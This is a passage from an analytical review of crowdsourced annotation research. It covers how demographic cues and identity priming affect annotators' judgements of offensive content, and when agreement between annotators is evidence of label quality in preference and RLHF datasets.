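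The analysis covered 1,260 descriptions by White native English speakers and measured, among other things, how many strongly subjective words they contained. Without tags, the only clear difference in this measure was that White bartenders were described with more of these words than Black bartenders. With tags, that difference remained, and male bartenders and firefighters were also described with more subjective words than their female counterparts. White men now used more of these words for other White men than for anyone else, and mentioned their character or mood more often. White women showed no similar preference for White women.

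The tags were subjective words, so workers could have copied their style, but copying alone would presumably have affected all the photos about equally. Otterbacher suggests that the tags gave workers an idea of the descriptions' purpose and audience, which earlier research had found to encourage this kind of bias.

The results fit the theory less neatly than Otterbacher suggests. She predicted a gender difference for police officers, only 14% of whom are women, but not for bartenders, since slightly over half of American bartenders are women. A difference appeared for bartenders but not for police officers. Each combination of race, gender and profession had only one photo, so workers may have been reacting to a particular face. Otterbacher also analysed the two versions of the task separately and didn't test whether the bias was significantly larger with tags. Bias can be statistically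 significant in one version and not in the other even if its size barely differs between them.

Race and gender were visible with and without the tags, so this experiment also didn't reveal or hide anyone's group. It therefore doesn't directly contradict the idea that Sap and colleagues' cue corrected a bias. But it suggests that adding something to the screen can change how annotators respond to race and gender, even if the addition mentions neither. Sap and colleagues told their workers how race might matter, whereas Otterbacher deliberately gave vague instructions. A cue without an explanation may leave more room for stereotypes, though neither experiment tested this.

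### Experiments in which the author's group made little difference

Two later experiments varied the author's identity at random and found almost no effect. In *Who Gets Flagged?*, Feezell, Conroy and colleagues (2023) showed 2,500 Americans short social media feeds and asked which posts they would report for breaking a platform's rules. Four posts were inflammatory, including one calling all police officers racist and another saying that terrorists deserve torture. The author's name and photo indicated a Black man, a Black woman, a White man or a White woman, and a control version gave no identity. None of the four identities changed the reporting rate significantly from the control. Whether participants shared the author's race or gender made no difference either.

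*Citizen preferences for online hate speech regulation* (Munzert, Traunmüller and colleagues, 2025) showed 2,622 people in Germany and the United States eight invented posts each, varying what the posts said, who said it and whom they attacked. On a hatefulness scale of 0 to 100, extreme threats of violence scored 42 points higher than moderate discrimination. The study found positive evidence that the identities of the sender and the target had no effect, which is stronger than failing to detect one. Political loyalty was an exception among Americans, who judged attacks on their own side more harshly.

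These results are compatible with the large effect for reclaimed slurs. Identity seems to matter most when it changes what the words mean, so the average effect over ordinary posts could be close to zero even if annotators need the cue to judge a few of them correctly. "Women should be killed" is a threat whoever writes it, and calling all police officers racist means much the same from a Black author as from a White one. Munzert and colleagues also used only attackers from outside the group they attacked, so no post showed an insider reclaiming a slur. The participants in both studies were survey respondents, not paid annotators producing training data, and may have judged differently from people who label hundreds of items.

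AI judges can respond to the same cues. *Auditing multimodal large language models for context-aware content moderation* found that OpenAI's GPT-4o took an author's race into account when judging racist language and reclaimed slurs, much as human annotators did. Teams that replace annotators with a model therefore still have to decide whether to show it the cue.

No published experiment seems to have tested whether showing annotators a demographic cue changes how they compare AI responses. One of the closest is *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* (2026), in which people rated replies to toxic messages. About 2,400 people saw only the message and the reply, and a similar number also saw some context. The two groups gave largely similar ratings. But the study tested context in general, and participants rated replies instead of choosing between two.

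The findings on tweets don't transfer easily to comparisons of AI responses, because an AI has no race or gender. A demographic cue would more likely be about the user who asked the question or a person the response describes. For example, an annotator might prefer a simpler explanation of a mortgage when the user has a woman's name. This risk is plausible, but nobody appears to have measured it.

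### Hiding, randomising and swapping the cue

The simplest remedy is to hide the person's group unless annotators need it to apply the criterion. An annotator doesn't need to know an author's race to check a date, but does need to know the author's group to apply Dorn and colleagues' definition of harm. Garg and colleagues call information about the speaker a "double-edged sword" because it can show that an apparently offensive term is harmless, but can also trigger an annotator's existing prejudices.

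Annotators can still see a writer's dialect when the demographic label is hidden, so requesters may also need to explain unfamiliar language. In *Mitigating Biases to Embrace Diversity*, Hou (2024) wrote guidelines for labelling offensive language that covered casual and non-mainstream usage. On two relabelled datasets, human and AI annotations agreed more than they had under the original instructions, which asked for annotators' own views. Higher agreement doesn't prove the labels were right, but requesters could use guidelines like these to explain a dialect without guessing anyone's race.

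Garg and colleagues also describe a method that uses GPT-3 to rewrite tweets from African American English into English typical of White users. If the rewritten tweet counted as non-toxic, Zhou and colleagues, who used this method, relabelled the original as non-toxic too. A model trained on the new labels wrongly flagged fewer tweets in African American English. The method relies on the rewrite preserving the tweet's meaning, so a rewrite that softened a real insult would produce a wrong label.

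If annotators see the author's group, the trained model generally needs that information too. Suppose insiders wrote half the posts in Dorn and colleagues' experiment and outsiders wrote the other half. A model trained only on the text would learn that about 49% of the posts were harmful, an average that fits neither group. Even when the researchers gave three language models information about the author, the models still wrongly flagged many posts by insiders. Those models are now old, and the GPT-4o result suggests that later ones use the information better.

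A requester can measure how much a demographic cue affects annotators by randomising which of them see it. Two similar groups judge the same items under identical instructions, but only one group sees the cue. Comparing their answers doesn't show which are better, so the requester should keep the two sets of labels separate until somebody has decided whether the criterion takes the author's group into account.

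A requester can test whether annotators treat demographic groups differently by changing only the demographic cue on otherwise identical items. For example, all annotators could compare the same two AI answers to the same question, with a man's name on the question for half of them and a woman's name for the other half. If the criterion is factual accuracy, any systematic difference between the two halves' judgements is a bias. If the criterion is how well the answer suits the user, a difference might be legitimate, and the requester would have to find out why it arose.

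To find out whether annotators would react to a demographic cue in ordinary work, researchers should show the two versions to different people. In *COBRA Frames* (2023), the same annotators saw a statement in two contexts, rated how offensive it was in each, and then chose the context that made it more offensive. This is a good way to check that context can change a statement's meaning. But it is a poor way to test how annotators would react in ordinary work, because people who see both versions side by side can tell what the researchers are interested in.

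Some swaps also change the meaning of the text. If a requester attributes a tweet in African American English to a White author, annotators may take it as mockery. Dorn and colleagues instead asked annotators to suppose that the author belonged to a certain group, which avoids giving them false information but makes the purpose of the question obvious.

Repeating Sap and colleagues' experiment with four randomly assigned groups could separate the effect of the race label from that of the dialect explanation. One group would see only the tweets, another would also see the author's likely race, a third would see the tweets with an explanation of the dialect, and a fourth would see all three. The tweets should include both harmless uses of the dialect and real abuse, as classified beforehand by speakers of the dialect. If the explanation alone stopped annotators from flagging the harmless tweets,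 the requester wouldn't need to show the author's race. If the race label stopped them from flagging harmless tweets but also made them miss real abuse, it would replace one bias with another.

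## Making annotators think about their own identity

A task can remind annotators of their own demographic groups as easily as of the author's. Suppose people are labelling posts about immigration. The requester could ask on a form whether they have ever moved to another country, which records a fact about them. Asking them to recall that move just before labelling makes the fact salient. The requester could also ask people who have never migrated to predict how a migrant would judge each post, which elicits their guess about somebody else's view.

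Recording annotators' demographics lets a requester compare the answers of different groups. Reminding annotators of their identity may change those answers. If annotators are asked to judge as another group would, their answers show only what they believe about that group, which may be wrong. A single task can easily mix recording with reminding, because a demographic form filled in before the labelling can also make annotators think about their identity.

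### Where to put the demographic form

Hettiachchi, Holcombe-James and colleagues (2023), in *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations*, had 109 Mechanical Turk workers label tweets for hate speech against women. They asked the workers about gender, politics and income at the end, because earlier research had found that asking at the start can make people more self-aware and influence their later answers. They didn't test whether the order made a difference in their own task.

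In the first round of labelling, women tagged 42.4% of tweets as hate speech and men tagged 31.4%. The gender question can't have caused this difference, since nobody had seen it yet, but tweets abusing women may bring gender to mind anyway. In a second round, which split hate speech into five categories, the difference between women and men wasn't statistically significant.

If the questions come last, the labelling may affect the answers. Hettiachchi and colleagues also gave their workers a questionnaire about sexist attitudes after the labelling. Someone who has just judged 30 tweets, many of them abusive, might answer it differently from someone who hasn't. This matters little for facts such as age, but more for attitudes. A requester can avoid both problems by collecting the information in a separate session well before the task, or by using details that annotators have already given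 the crowdwork site.

### A conversation about lived experience

Some researchers deliberately prompt annotators to think about their own identity. In *Activating the Annotator*, Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed (2026) argue that classification tasks encourage annotators to apply a definition quickly and treat their own history as a bias to suppress. Hettiachchi and colleagues' interviews with nine other workers give this some support. One said that requesters "are not looking for my opinion", although another thought requesters were paying partly for personal experience.

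Munir and colleagues recruited 104 annotators in the United States and Canada. Half had experience relevant to the posts they would judge, such as having migrated. The study used 30 invented posts, ten each on immigration, religion, and gender and sexuality, and each annotator judged one set of ten. Every post could pass for ordinary commentary, but someone from the group it concerned might read it differently. One was "There's nothing wrong with wanting your hometown to stay recognizable."

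Before labelling, 60 of the annotators described their connection to the topic and read a short story about a public dispute. The immigration story was about a heated town meeting on housing for undocumented migrants. An AI interviewer then asked how their own lives related to the story, over about five exchanges. It was instructed to explore areas such as upbringing, language, class and race without naming them as categories. A language model turned the answers into a first-person account, averaging 174 words, which the annotator reviewed and could reopen while labelling.

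The other 44 had no story, conversation or account, and described their connection to the topic only after labelling. Both groups rated each post from 1 (not harmful) to 5 (clearly harmful), explained the rating in at least 50 words, and rated how relevant their identity or experience felt.

| | Conversation first | No conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Average harm rating | 3.12 | 2.78 |
| Average relevance of own identity | 3.35 | 2.94 |
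| Average entropy per post | 2.05 bits | 1.88 bits |
| Krippendorff's alpha, all posts | 0.066 | 0.111 |
| Alpha, immigration | 0.096 | 0.082 |
| Alpha, religion | 0.001 | 0.103 |
| Alpha, gender and sexuality | 0.031 | 0.130 |

Entropy measures how evenly people's ratings of a post are spread across the five options. If p is the share of people choosing an option, entropy is the sum of −p log₂ p over all the options. It is 0 bits if everyone chooses the same rating, 1 bit if they split evenly between two, and a maximum of about 2.32 bits if they split evenly among all five. Both groups were therefore close to the maximum. Entropy doesn't depend on how far apart the ratings are, so an even split between 1 and 2 has the same entropy as one between 1 and 5.

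Krippendorff's alpha compares people's disagreement about the same post with the disagreement expected if all the ratings were shuffled among the posts:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

As with kappa, 0 means agreement no better than chance, but the version used here also treats ratings that are far apart as a bigger disagreement than neighbouring ones. Values this low would be worrying in most datasets, but Munir and colleagues deliberately wrote posts that people would read differently, so only the comparison between the two groups is informative.

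The control group also received some priming, because the instructions for the written explanations invited everybody to mention whether their identity, values or experience had affected their reading. The experiment therefore compares a strong reminder with a weak one, and probably understates the difference between a strong reminder and none.

### Hidden perspectives or a wish to please

Munir and colleagues conclude that the conversation brought out perspectives that annotators already had but would not otherwise have used. They acknowledge that participants may instead have given higher harm ratings because they worked out what the researchers seemed to want. Psychologists use the term "demand characteristics" for the clues that make this possible. The treatment, like the race labels on tweets, hinted at what the researchers were interested in.

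Their main reply is that the conversation made ratings more varied. If it had simply taught everyone that the posts were harmful, people should have agreed more. Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the extra variety either, because the two groups wrote explanations of almost the same length and the conversation group didn't spend significantly less time on each post.

But annotators' wish to please researchers can also make their ratings more varied. Suppose ten people would all have rated a post "likely not harmful". After the conversation, five of them decide that the researchers want them to find harm, and they switch to "likely harmful". Entropy rises from 0 to 1 bit, although nobody has revealed a hidden perspective. Annotators may also give more varied responses if they think the researchers want personal reactions.

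The results differ by subject, and the gender posts support the researchers best. The average harm rating for these posts hardly changed (2.94 without the conversation, 2.88 with it), but entropy rose from 1.74 to 2.11 bits, so people moved in opposite directions, which pressure to find harm wouldn't cause. However, this result is based on six posts, with 12 people in each group.

For posts about religion, the average rating rose from 2.53 to 3.33 while the spread of ratings stayed about the same, so annotators' ratings rose together. Alpha still fell, which can happen without more disagreement about individual posts. If the posts' average ratings become more similar, shuffling ratings between posts changes the amount of disagreement less, and alpha moves towards zero.

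More than half the participants judged the immigration posts, where alpha rose slightly. The published averages imply that harm ratings for these posts rose from about 2.75 to 3.09, but people who had the conversation rated their own identity as barely more relevant than the control group did (3.36 compared with 3.26). This is odd if the conversation worked by making identity salient. Uneven group sizes also affected entropy here, because small samples tend to underestimate it and only 20 people judged these posts without the conversation, compared with 36 who had it. A standard correction would remove only about 0.02 bits of the overall difference of 0.17.

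The stories may have influenced the ratings too. In the religion story, a public figure attacks a bakery for celebrating a minority holiday, and followers flood its page with hostile reviews. Harm ratings rose most for posts about religion. In the gender story, students on both sides of an argument say they have suffered discrimination. Harm ratings for posts about gender didn't increase. Nobody tested the stories on their own, but reading about a hostile campaign could make people more alert to hostility, regardless of what they remember about their own lives.

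Munir and colleagues analysed 240 written explanations from 24 participants. After the conversation, 50.8% of explanations relied on the annotator's own experience, group membership or familiarity with a type of rhetoric, compared with 20.8% in the control group. Another 12.5% relied only on the post's literal wording, compared with 40.8% in the control group. The change was largest among people without the experience the researchers had screened for. They often drew on something else, such as class or a regional upbringing when judging posts about gender.

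This is good evidence that the conversation changed the reasons people gave, but weaker evidence that it changed how they reached their ratings, because people who had just been asked about their lives would most naturally oblige the researcher in their explanations. Two of the 12 participants in the conversation group ended all ten explanations with the same sentence, and 44% of the group's explanations had no detectable connection to the account of the annotator's life.

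Five of the 12 accounts that the researchers checked also contained something the conversation didn't support, so a few annotators may have been responding partly to a language model's version of their experience.

Munir and colleagues argue that the harm and entropy results, unlike the identity ratings, don't depend on self-report. But participants also chose their harm ratings, and could adjust them just as easily. A third group would help separate the explanations if it read the story and discussed the topic for the same length of time, without talking about their own lives. Including some posts that are harmless on any reading would also help. If the conversation raised harm ratings for those too, it would be making people more inclined to see harm in general.

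### What thirty reflective annotators can show

In *Label from Somewhere*, Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026) asked annotators to reflect on their identity during the judgement as well as before it. Thirty crowdworkers first listed their ethnicity, gender and ability, and noted how each had helped or hindered them in life. They then rated the fairness of two short advertisements, one for a secretarial job and one for a beauty product. Finally, they highlighted passages that seemed fair or unfair, tagged each with the parts of their identity that had shaped their view, and explained why. Five later gave hour-long interviews.

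The answers gave more specific information than a demographic form would have. One Black woman cited her gender when she criticised the job advertisement and her ethnicity when she criticised the beauty advertisement. Another participant first rated the job advertisement "very fair", then noticed that its requirement for native English speakers would exclude fluent bilingual people. Several described the limits of their perspective, such as having no first-hand understanding of disability.

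Participants' tags didn't always match their reasons. One person wrote mainly that people on low incomes can't afford luxury products, but tagged the passage with her gender. A requester who analysed only the tags would have misunderstood her reasoning.

The work was slow, taking an average of 32 minutes for two texts, and sometimes upsetting. One man became emotional when he recalled trying to fit in as a child, and a White woman felt guilty about her advantages. Other participants wrote almost nothing, in one case just "Women". Arzberger and colleagues interpret some of these minimal answers as a way of withdrawing from a demanding task, though a crowdworker may also just have been in a hurry. Munir and colleagues' participants also disclosed discrimination and insecure immigration status. Their median session lasted 51 minutes, compared with 44 for the control group.

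A study can show that something is possible without a control group. Crowdworkers can connect a judgement to their own lives in a web form, and some find doing so painful. These results would help anyone designing a similar task, and a single report of distress is enough to show that the risk exists.

The study can't show how the same people would have judged without the reflection. The woman who changed her mind about the job advertisement had also just reread it, which might have been enough to change her mind. The study also can't show how common the discomfort was, since Arzberger and colleagues invited everyone to an interview and only five took part. They were exploring what annotators would do with such a tool, and didn't claim to measure its effect on labels.

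### Setting one's own view aside

Munir and colleagues wanted annotators to draw on their background, but a reminder can also ask them to guard against it. In *Understanding and Mitigating Worker Biases in the Crowdsourced Collection of Subjective Judgments*, Hube, Fetahu and Gadiraju (2019) asked crowdworkers to label statements on controversial topics as neutral or opinionated. Workers with strong opinions gave biased labels, even when they were experienced. The researchers therefore tried awareness reminders, which told workers that the topics were controversial and that their own opinions might affect their judgement. A worker who sees such a reminder could overcorrect by labelling a statement as opinionated because they agree with it.

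In another version of the task, workers had to choose the label they thought most other workers would choose, a technique called social projection. According to Hettiachchi and colleagues, this made the labels more consistent. It also changed the question from whether a statement is neutral to what other people will say about it. If most workers share a political assumption, they can all predict one another correctly and still mislabel the statement. (Paying workers for matching others adds a financial incentive to do this.)

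Consistency is therefore a poor measure of whether the bias has gone. *LimitBias! Measuring Worker Biases in the Crowdsourced Collection of Subjective Judgments*, by Hube, Fetahu and Gadiraju, uses a more direct check, comparing workers' opinions on a topic with their labels. If supporters of a policy keep labelling favourable statements as neutral and opponents don't, the bias is still there.

### Judging on another group's behalf

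Annotators sometimes have to predict a particular group's view instead of the majority's. Testing those predictions requires the group's own answers. Weerasooriya, Zampieri and colleagues (2023), in *Vicarious Offense and Noise Audit of Offensive Speech Classifiers*, collected predictions and people's own answers for 2,310 YouTube comments on American news videos. The annotators were about 750 Democrats, Republicans and Independents. Roughly 20 people judged each comment, including at least six from each political group. Each person said whether the comment offended them and how offensive people from the other two groups would find it.

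Democrats and Independents predicted each other's reactions reasonably well, but both were poor at predicting what would offend Republicans. Republicans were the worst at predicting the other two. One possible reason is that people expect their opponents to object to a comment's politics and underestimate how much they object to its language. Among comments containing one common swear word, Republicans found 94% offensive and Democrats 88%. This is only weak support for the explanation, which Weerasooriya and colleagues didn't test.

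The most important finding is that, of all the predictions, Democrats and Independents agreed most closely about what Republicans would find offensive, yet they were often wrong. A requester who hired only Democrats and Independents to judge on Republicans' behalf would get consistent labels and might reasonably think the method was working, because the errors could be seen only by comparing the predictions with Republicans' own answers.

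Annotators gave both their own views and predictions, and the questions about other parties may have made them think of themselves as party members. Their own views could therefore differ from what they would have given in a task that never mentioned politics. A requester who needs both could collect the personal views first, or use different people for the predictions.

To find out what offends Republicans, it is better to ask Republicans than to have others predict their answers. Predictions are more useful for studying how well groups understand each other. They may also help when annotators know a community well but don't belong to it, provided the requester checks a sample of the predictions against members' own answers.

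### Giving an AI judge an identity

Requesters can also tell an AI judge to answer as a member of a demographic group. In *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?*, Schäfer, Combs and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o and an early version of Claude rate how offensive or polite texts were, on five-point scales. Some prompts gave the model a human annotator's gender, race, age, occupation and education. Others gave irrelevant details, such as a star sign and house number. The demographic details changed ratings by an average of 0.16 to 0.25 points, but some changes from the irrelevant details were larger. Schäfer and colleagues argue that the demographic details had more systematic effects, because the irrelevant ones produced no clear pattern. But a changed rating doesn't show that the model has adopted a group's view. Without any demographic details, both models' ratings were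 closer to White annotators' ratings than to Black annotators', by about 0.2 points for offensiveness and 0.15 for politeness.

The wording of the prompt also matters. In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025) asked five open models to write self-descriptions and answer survey questions as people from different groups. Suggesting the group through a name such as "Ms. Garcia", or presenting the details as an interview, produced fewer stereotypes and a closer match to real survey answers than some more direct prompts did. Neither task involved judging, but a requester who uses such prompts for judging, like one who asks Democrats to predict Republicans' responses, needs the group's own answers to check the results.

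### Choosing which answer to collect

An annotator might rate a post "likely not harmful" in an ordinary task, but "likely harmful" if she had first spent ten minutes recalling her own experience of migration. Before asking annotators to think about their identity, a requester should decide which of these ratings the data is supposed to contain, and why. The recollection is part of the measurement if the requester wants the second rating, but contaminates the data if the requester wants the first.

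The second rating may well be better for a study of how migrants interpret coded language, because the annotator has had time to recognise a phrase she has heard before. But if the task has a written standard, such as checking whether a post breaks a platform's rules, her personal history shouldn't change the answer unless the rules call for knowledge she gained from it.

Making annotators think about their identity can bias results even in descriptive annotation, where they are asked for their own views. Suppose a developer wants to know how users react to a chatbot's replies. Users don't discuss their upbringing with an interviewer before reading each reply, so annotators who did would report honest reactions that few users would have.

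None of these experiments measured whether priming changes which of two AI responses people choose. Suppose a user asks for advice about moving abroad. An annotator who has just recalled her own move might notice that one response leaves out an important visa rule. She might also prefer whichever response sounds more like her own story. A requester could test for both effects by asking a randomly chosen group of annotators to recall their own moves before judging, having the rest judge the same pairs without doing so, and having immigration lawyers check the advice.

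## When agreement between annotators is evidence of quality

Requesters usually don't know the right answers to the items they send out, so they often compare annotators' answers with each other. Some only report this inter-annotator agreement, so that readers can see how consistent the labels are. Others remove items that annotators disagreed on, which changes what the dataset covers. Still others drop annotators whose answers often differ from everyone else's, which changes whose judgements the dataset contains.

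Annotators can agree with each other without applying the requester's standard. To test whether they apply it, a requester can mix in gold questions, which are items whose answers it has fixed in advance. If a company wants brief answers and all its annotators like long ones, they will agree with each other but fail the gold questions. Passing gold questions shows only that annotators apply the requester's standard, which may itself be poor.

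### How agreement can reveal accuracy

The case for agreement rests on three premises: each item has one right answer, annotators usually find it, and they make their errors independently. Suppose each item has two options and every annotator is right with probability p. Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

If two equally accurate annotators choose between two labels and their errors are independent, they agree on 82% of items when each is right 90% of the time, 68% when each is right 80% of the time, and 50% when both guess. A requester can therefore estimate their accuracy from how often they agree, without knowing any of the correct answers.

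The same reasoning ranks individuals. An annotator who is right with probability q agrees with a colleague who is right with probability p this often:

agreement = qp + (1 − q)(1 − p)

When annotators choose between two labels and their colleagues are right 80% of the time, someone with 90% accuracy agrees with each colleague on 74% of items, someone with 60% accuracy on 56%, and someone who clicks at random on 50%. *Generalizing Hate Speech Detection Using Multi-Task Learning* (2022) explicitly assumes that if most annotators do good work, one who routinely disagrees with the majority is probably doing poor work. The researchers still checked such annotators' answers by hand before blacklisting anyone.

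### Where the premises fail

If annotators share a preference for confident prose, their errors are no longer independent, because an assertive tone can hide mistakes from them, as it did from the crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' study. Suppose annotators must choose the more accurate response in each of 100 pairs. In 70 pairs, nothing misleads them, and each annotator picks the right response 90% of the time. In the other 30, the less accurate response sounds more confident, and each annotator picks that one 90% of the time.

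These annotators are right 66% of the time, but any two of them agree on about 82% of pairs, which by the first formula would mean they are right 90% of the time. An additional annotator who looked everything up and was right about 95% of both sorts of pair would agree with each colleague on only 64% of pairs, so a requester who ranked people by agreement would put the most accurate annotator last.

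The example also violates the assumption that annotators usually find the right answer, because most of them get those 30 pairs wrong. When p is below one half, the relationship in the second formula reverses, so more accurate annotators agree with their colleagues less.

Questions of taste have no single right answer. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) gives an example from Stiennon and colleagues' data, in which 22 annotators compared two summaries of a post about a road trip. One summary was about whether the writer should revisit childhood memories or go somewhere new. The other was much the same, but began with the best route across the US. Eleven annotators chose each summary, and there is no reason to think either group made a mistake.

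On another pair, all 22 annotators chose the same summary. It clearly stated that the writer was dating a married man who still lived with his wife, while the other summary was garbled. Agreement was higher because this pair was easier to judge, not because the annotators were more careful. A requester can therefore raise agreement by choosing pairs in which one summary is obviously better.

Written instructions reduce this problem but don't remove it. Liu and colleagues gave their annotators a structured protocol and still concluded that some preferences are "inherently ill-defined or non-universal". The repeated comparisons in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* showed that people are also inconsistent with their own earlier answers, so two people with identical tastes would sometimes disagree.

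### How projects have screened annotators

OpenAI's InstructGPT project compared applicants' judgements with those of its own researchers. Coyne reports that the project used a "soft" cut-off of 75% agreement and that the researchers also scored applicants' responses to sensitive prompts. Measuring agreement with the researchers suited the project because its stated aim was to align a model with their preferences. The 75% cut-off was also fairly demanding if the items were hard, since OpenAI's researchers had often disagreed with one another about difficult summaries.

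Coyne points out an inconsistency, though. The researchers also asked applicants how well they could identify speech that was sensitive for different groups, which suggests that the researchers wanted knowledge they lacked. But an applicant who recognised an insult the researchers had missed would have lost marks on the agreement test.

In its 2022 project, Anthropic selected annotators mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the model. It banned a few whose data was very poor, but otherwise did not filter annotators by agreement or any other direct measure of label quality. According to Gooding and Mansoor, Anthropic found that agreement between researchers and annotators was not a reliable guide to the quality of a conversation. Since annotators were free to interpret "helpful" and "harmless", removing those who read the words differently would have made little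 sense. As a result, some careless work presumably stayed in the data along with real differences of interpretation.

Requesters can use Coyne's three roles for annotators to help choose a quality check. Gold questions suit annotators who stand in for the designers. Agreement between annotators suits both this group and annotators who report facts, because both have a standard to converge on. Neither check suits annotators who represent the public's preferences, because a requester should expect members of the public to disagree with each other.

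More recent projects still judge annotators by their agreement with peers. *SLVMEval* (2026), a benchmark built from comparisons of long videos, flagged annotators who repeatedly gave a different answer when, for example, four out of five had chosen the same video. It also flagged unusually fast work and accuracy of 20% or lower on tasks where most people reached about 80%. The researchers manually reviewed annotators who showed several of these signs, and excluded 227 in total. Requiring several signs and a manual review makes annotators less likely to lose work for an unusual but careful judgement.

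*DynaSent* (2020), a dataset of positive and negative sentences, relied on agreement more heavily. It removed annotators who disagreed with the majority more than 80% of the time, had others relabel the sentences, and repeated the process. It then kept only the labels from the annotators who agreed with the majority most often. The researchers thought the labels improved, but admitted that they didn't know why the removed annotators disagreed and that the method could introduce bias. The 80% threshold was lenient and would mostly catch people who had misunderstood the task or weren't trying. Keeping only the top-ranked annotators' labels is a bigger risk, because those labels will agree well whether or not they are right.

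### Removing the items people disagree about

*Omni-Reward* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark of 3,725 response pairs for testing reward models on text, images, video, audio and 3D objects. Three PhD students in computer science, all co-authors, wrote criteria for the pairs and, for each criterion, chose the better response or called the two equal. The researchers discarded 23% of the samples because the criteria were too vague or too specific, and another 15% because the annotators reached no consensus. They report a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.701, which they describe as substantial agreement.

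The paper doesn't say whether the researchers calculated alpha before or after discarding the 15%. The two cuts add up to the reported total of 38%, so this second cut removed about a fifth of the samples that had passed the first (15 out of 77). The order could change alpha a great deal, for example if the three annotators gave three different answers on the samples removed by the second cut.

By chance, two annotators choosing among three options would differ at most about two-thirds of the time, so an alpha of 0.701 means they differed on no more than about 20% of the samples it covers. If it covers the discarded samples, those would account for nearly all of the disagreement, and the annotators would have had to be almost unanimous about the rest. More likely, 0.701 describes only the samples that were kept, and alpha for all the samples was nearer 0.45. But if the researchers also discarded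 samples on which two annotators chose one response and the third chose the other, 0.701 could be the figure for the whole set.

*AURA-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of how AI agents handle risk, avoids this confusion by stating that its alpha of 0.742 covers the retained samples. It also explains that it dropped eight others, four because they had no clear user request and four because they had more than one defensible label. The three annotators were unanimous on 165 of the 243 retained samples, split two to one on 67 and gave three different labels on 11, for an average agreement of 77.1%. Even if all three had differed on each of the eight dropped samples, including them would have lowered the average only to 74.6%.

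Dropping contested items makes sense for a benchmark, which needs a right answer to score models against. Yasunaga and colleagues excluded pairs on which three experts gave three different answers, or on which most of them saw no difference. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tested models only on pairs that people had called "much better", because judgements of "slightly better" were too inconsistent. But a high score on such a benchmark is no evidence that a reward model handles close or disputed pairs well.

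The case for removing low-agreement comparisons is weaker for training data. Gooding and Mansoor drew four sets of 2,000 comparisons from Stiennon and colleagues' data and trained a reward model on each. One set had the highest agreement, one the lowest, one a spread of agreement levels, and one was random. On 1,267 other comparisons, the model trained on the spread was the most accurate and the model trained on the lowest agreement was clearly the worst.

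They also checked how closely each model's scores matched experts' ratings of summaries of news articles. The figures are rank correlations, where 1 means that the model and the experts put the summaries in the same order and 0 means no relationship:

| Training set | Coherence | Factual consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Spread of agreement | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
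| Random | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |

Gooding and Mansoor conclude that training on pairs with a range of agreement is better than training only on those with the highest agreement, because pairs with an obvious winner teach a model only superficial differences. The results for coherence and relevance support this. But the model trained on the highest agreement was far better at judging whether a summary matched its source, so a developer who cares most about accuracy to the source might prefer high-agreement pairs. The poor result for the lowest agreement is unsurprising, because a label from an 11–11 split is close to random. It doesn't show that annotators in the minority judge badly. The experiment covered only summaries.

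### Who a threshold removes

Removing annotators has a different effect from removing items, because a person's disagreements may follow a pattern. Suppose ten people label 100 comments as harmful or harmless. Eight of them judge the comments the same way, but each mislabels one in ten at random. They consider 80 of the comments harmless, including 30 that contain a phrase used as a coded insult against migrants. The ninth annotator recognises the phrase, labels those 30 comments harmful and otherwise makes no mistakes. The tenth labels every comment harmless without reading it.

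| Annotator | Matches the majority | Kappa with the majority |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the eight | 90% | 0.72 |
| Recognises the phrase | 70% | 0.40 |
| Always clicks "harmless" | 80% | 0 |

A requester who removes anyone below 75% agreement will lose the ninth annotator and keep the tenth. Using kappa would reveal the tenth, but a strict enough cut-off would still remove the ninth. Removing the ninth changes none of the majority labels, but it raises average agreement between pairs of annotators from 77% to 80%. The dataset looks better, and its users can't see that one careful annotator found 30 of its "harmless" comments hostile. The ninth annotator could be wrong about the phrase, but the requester would have to read the comments to find out.

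*On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz, 2021) measures how well majority labels represent individual annotators. In a dataset of emotions, 27 of the 82 annotators had a kappa below 0.3 with the majority label for disgust. In a dataset of positive and negative texts, about a third of the 1,481 annotators had similarly low agreement. The researchers acknowledge that some of these annotators may have been careless or misunderstood the task.

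Carelessness is a less obvious explanation for differences between groups. In the second dataset, White annotators had an average kappa of 0.42 with the majority and Black annotators 0.37, a statistically significant difference. Men and women did not differ significantly, and neither did conservatives, moderates and liberals. The racial gap is small compared with the variation within each group, but a cut-off can still affect the groups unequally. If scores in each group followed a bell curve, removing annotators who scored below 0.2 would exclude about 20% of White annotators and 26% of Black annotators.

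The loss matters most when the people removed belong to the group that a text attacks. *When the Majority is Wrong* (Fleisig, Abebe and Klein, 2023) argues that members of this group are usually well placed to judge the harm, because they are affected by it and have relevant experience. Other raters may also heavily outnumber them. In the study's data, five people rated each comment, so a comment about a small minority might have one rater from that group or none.

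Fleisig and colleagues trained a model to predict each person's rating of how offensive a comment was, on a scale from 0 to 4. Given only the text, the model had an average error of 0.88. When it also had the annotator's demographics and answers to a short survey about their experience of online content, the error fell to 0.69. Its error in predicting the average rating from members of the targeted group fell from 0.76 to 0.59.

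The model's ability to predict ratings from annotators' backgrounds is good evidence against treating disagreement as random error, which can't be predicted that way. It is weaker evidence that people rate as members of groups. More than 91% of the combinations of demographic and survey answers belonged to a single annotator, so the model may partly have learned individual habits, such as rating everything harshly. Fleisig and colleagues warn against assuming that a group's members all think alike. They see predicted ratings as a way to find comments that need more human judgement, not as a substitute for hiring people from the group.

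#### Whether agreement catches spammers

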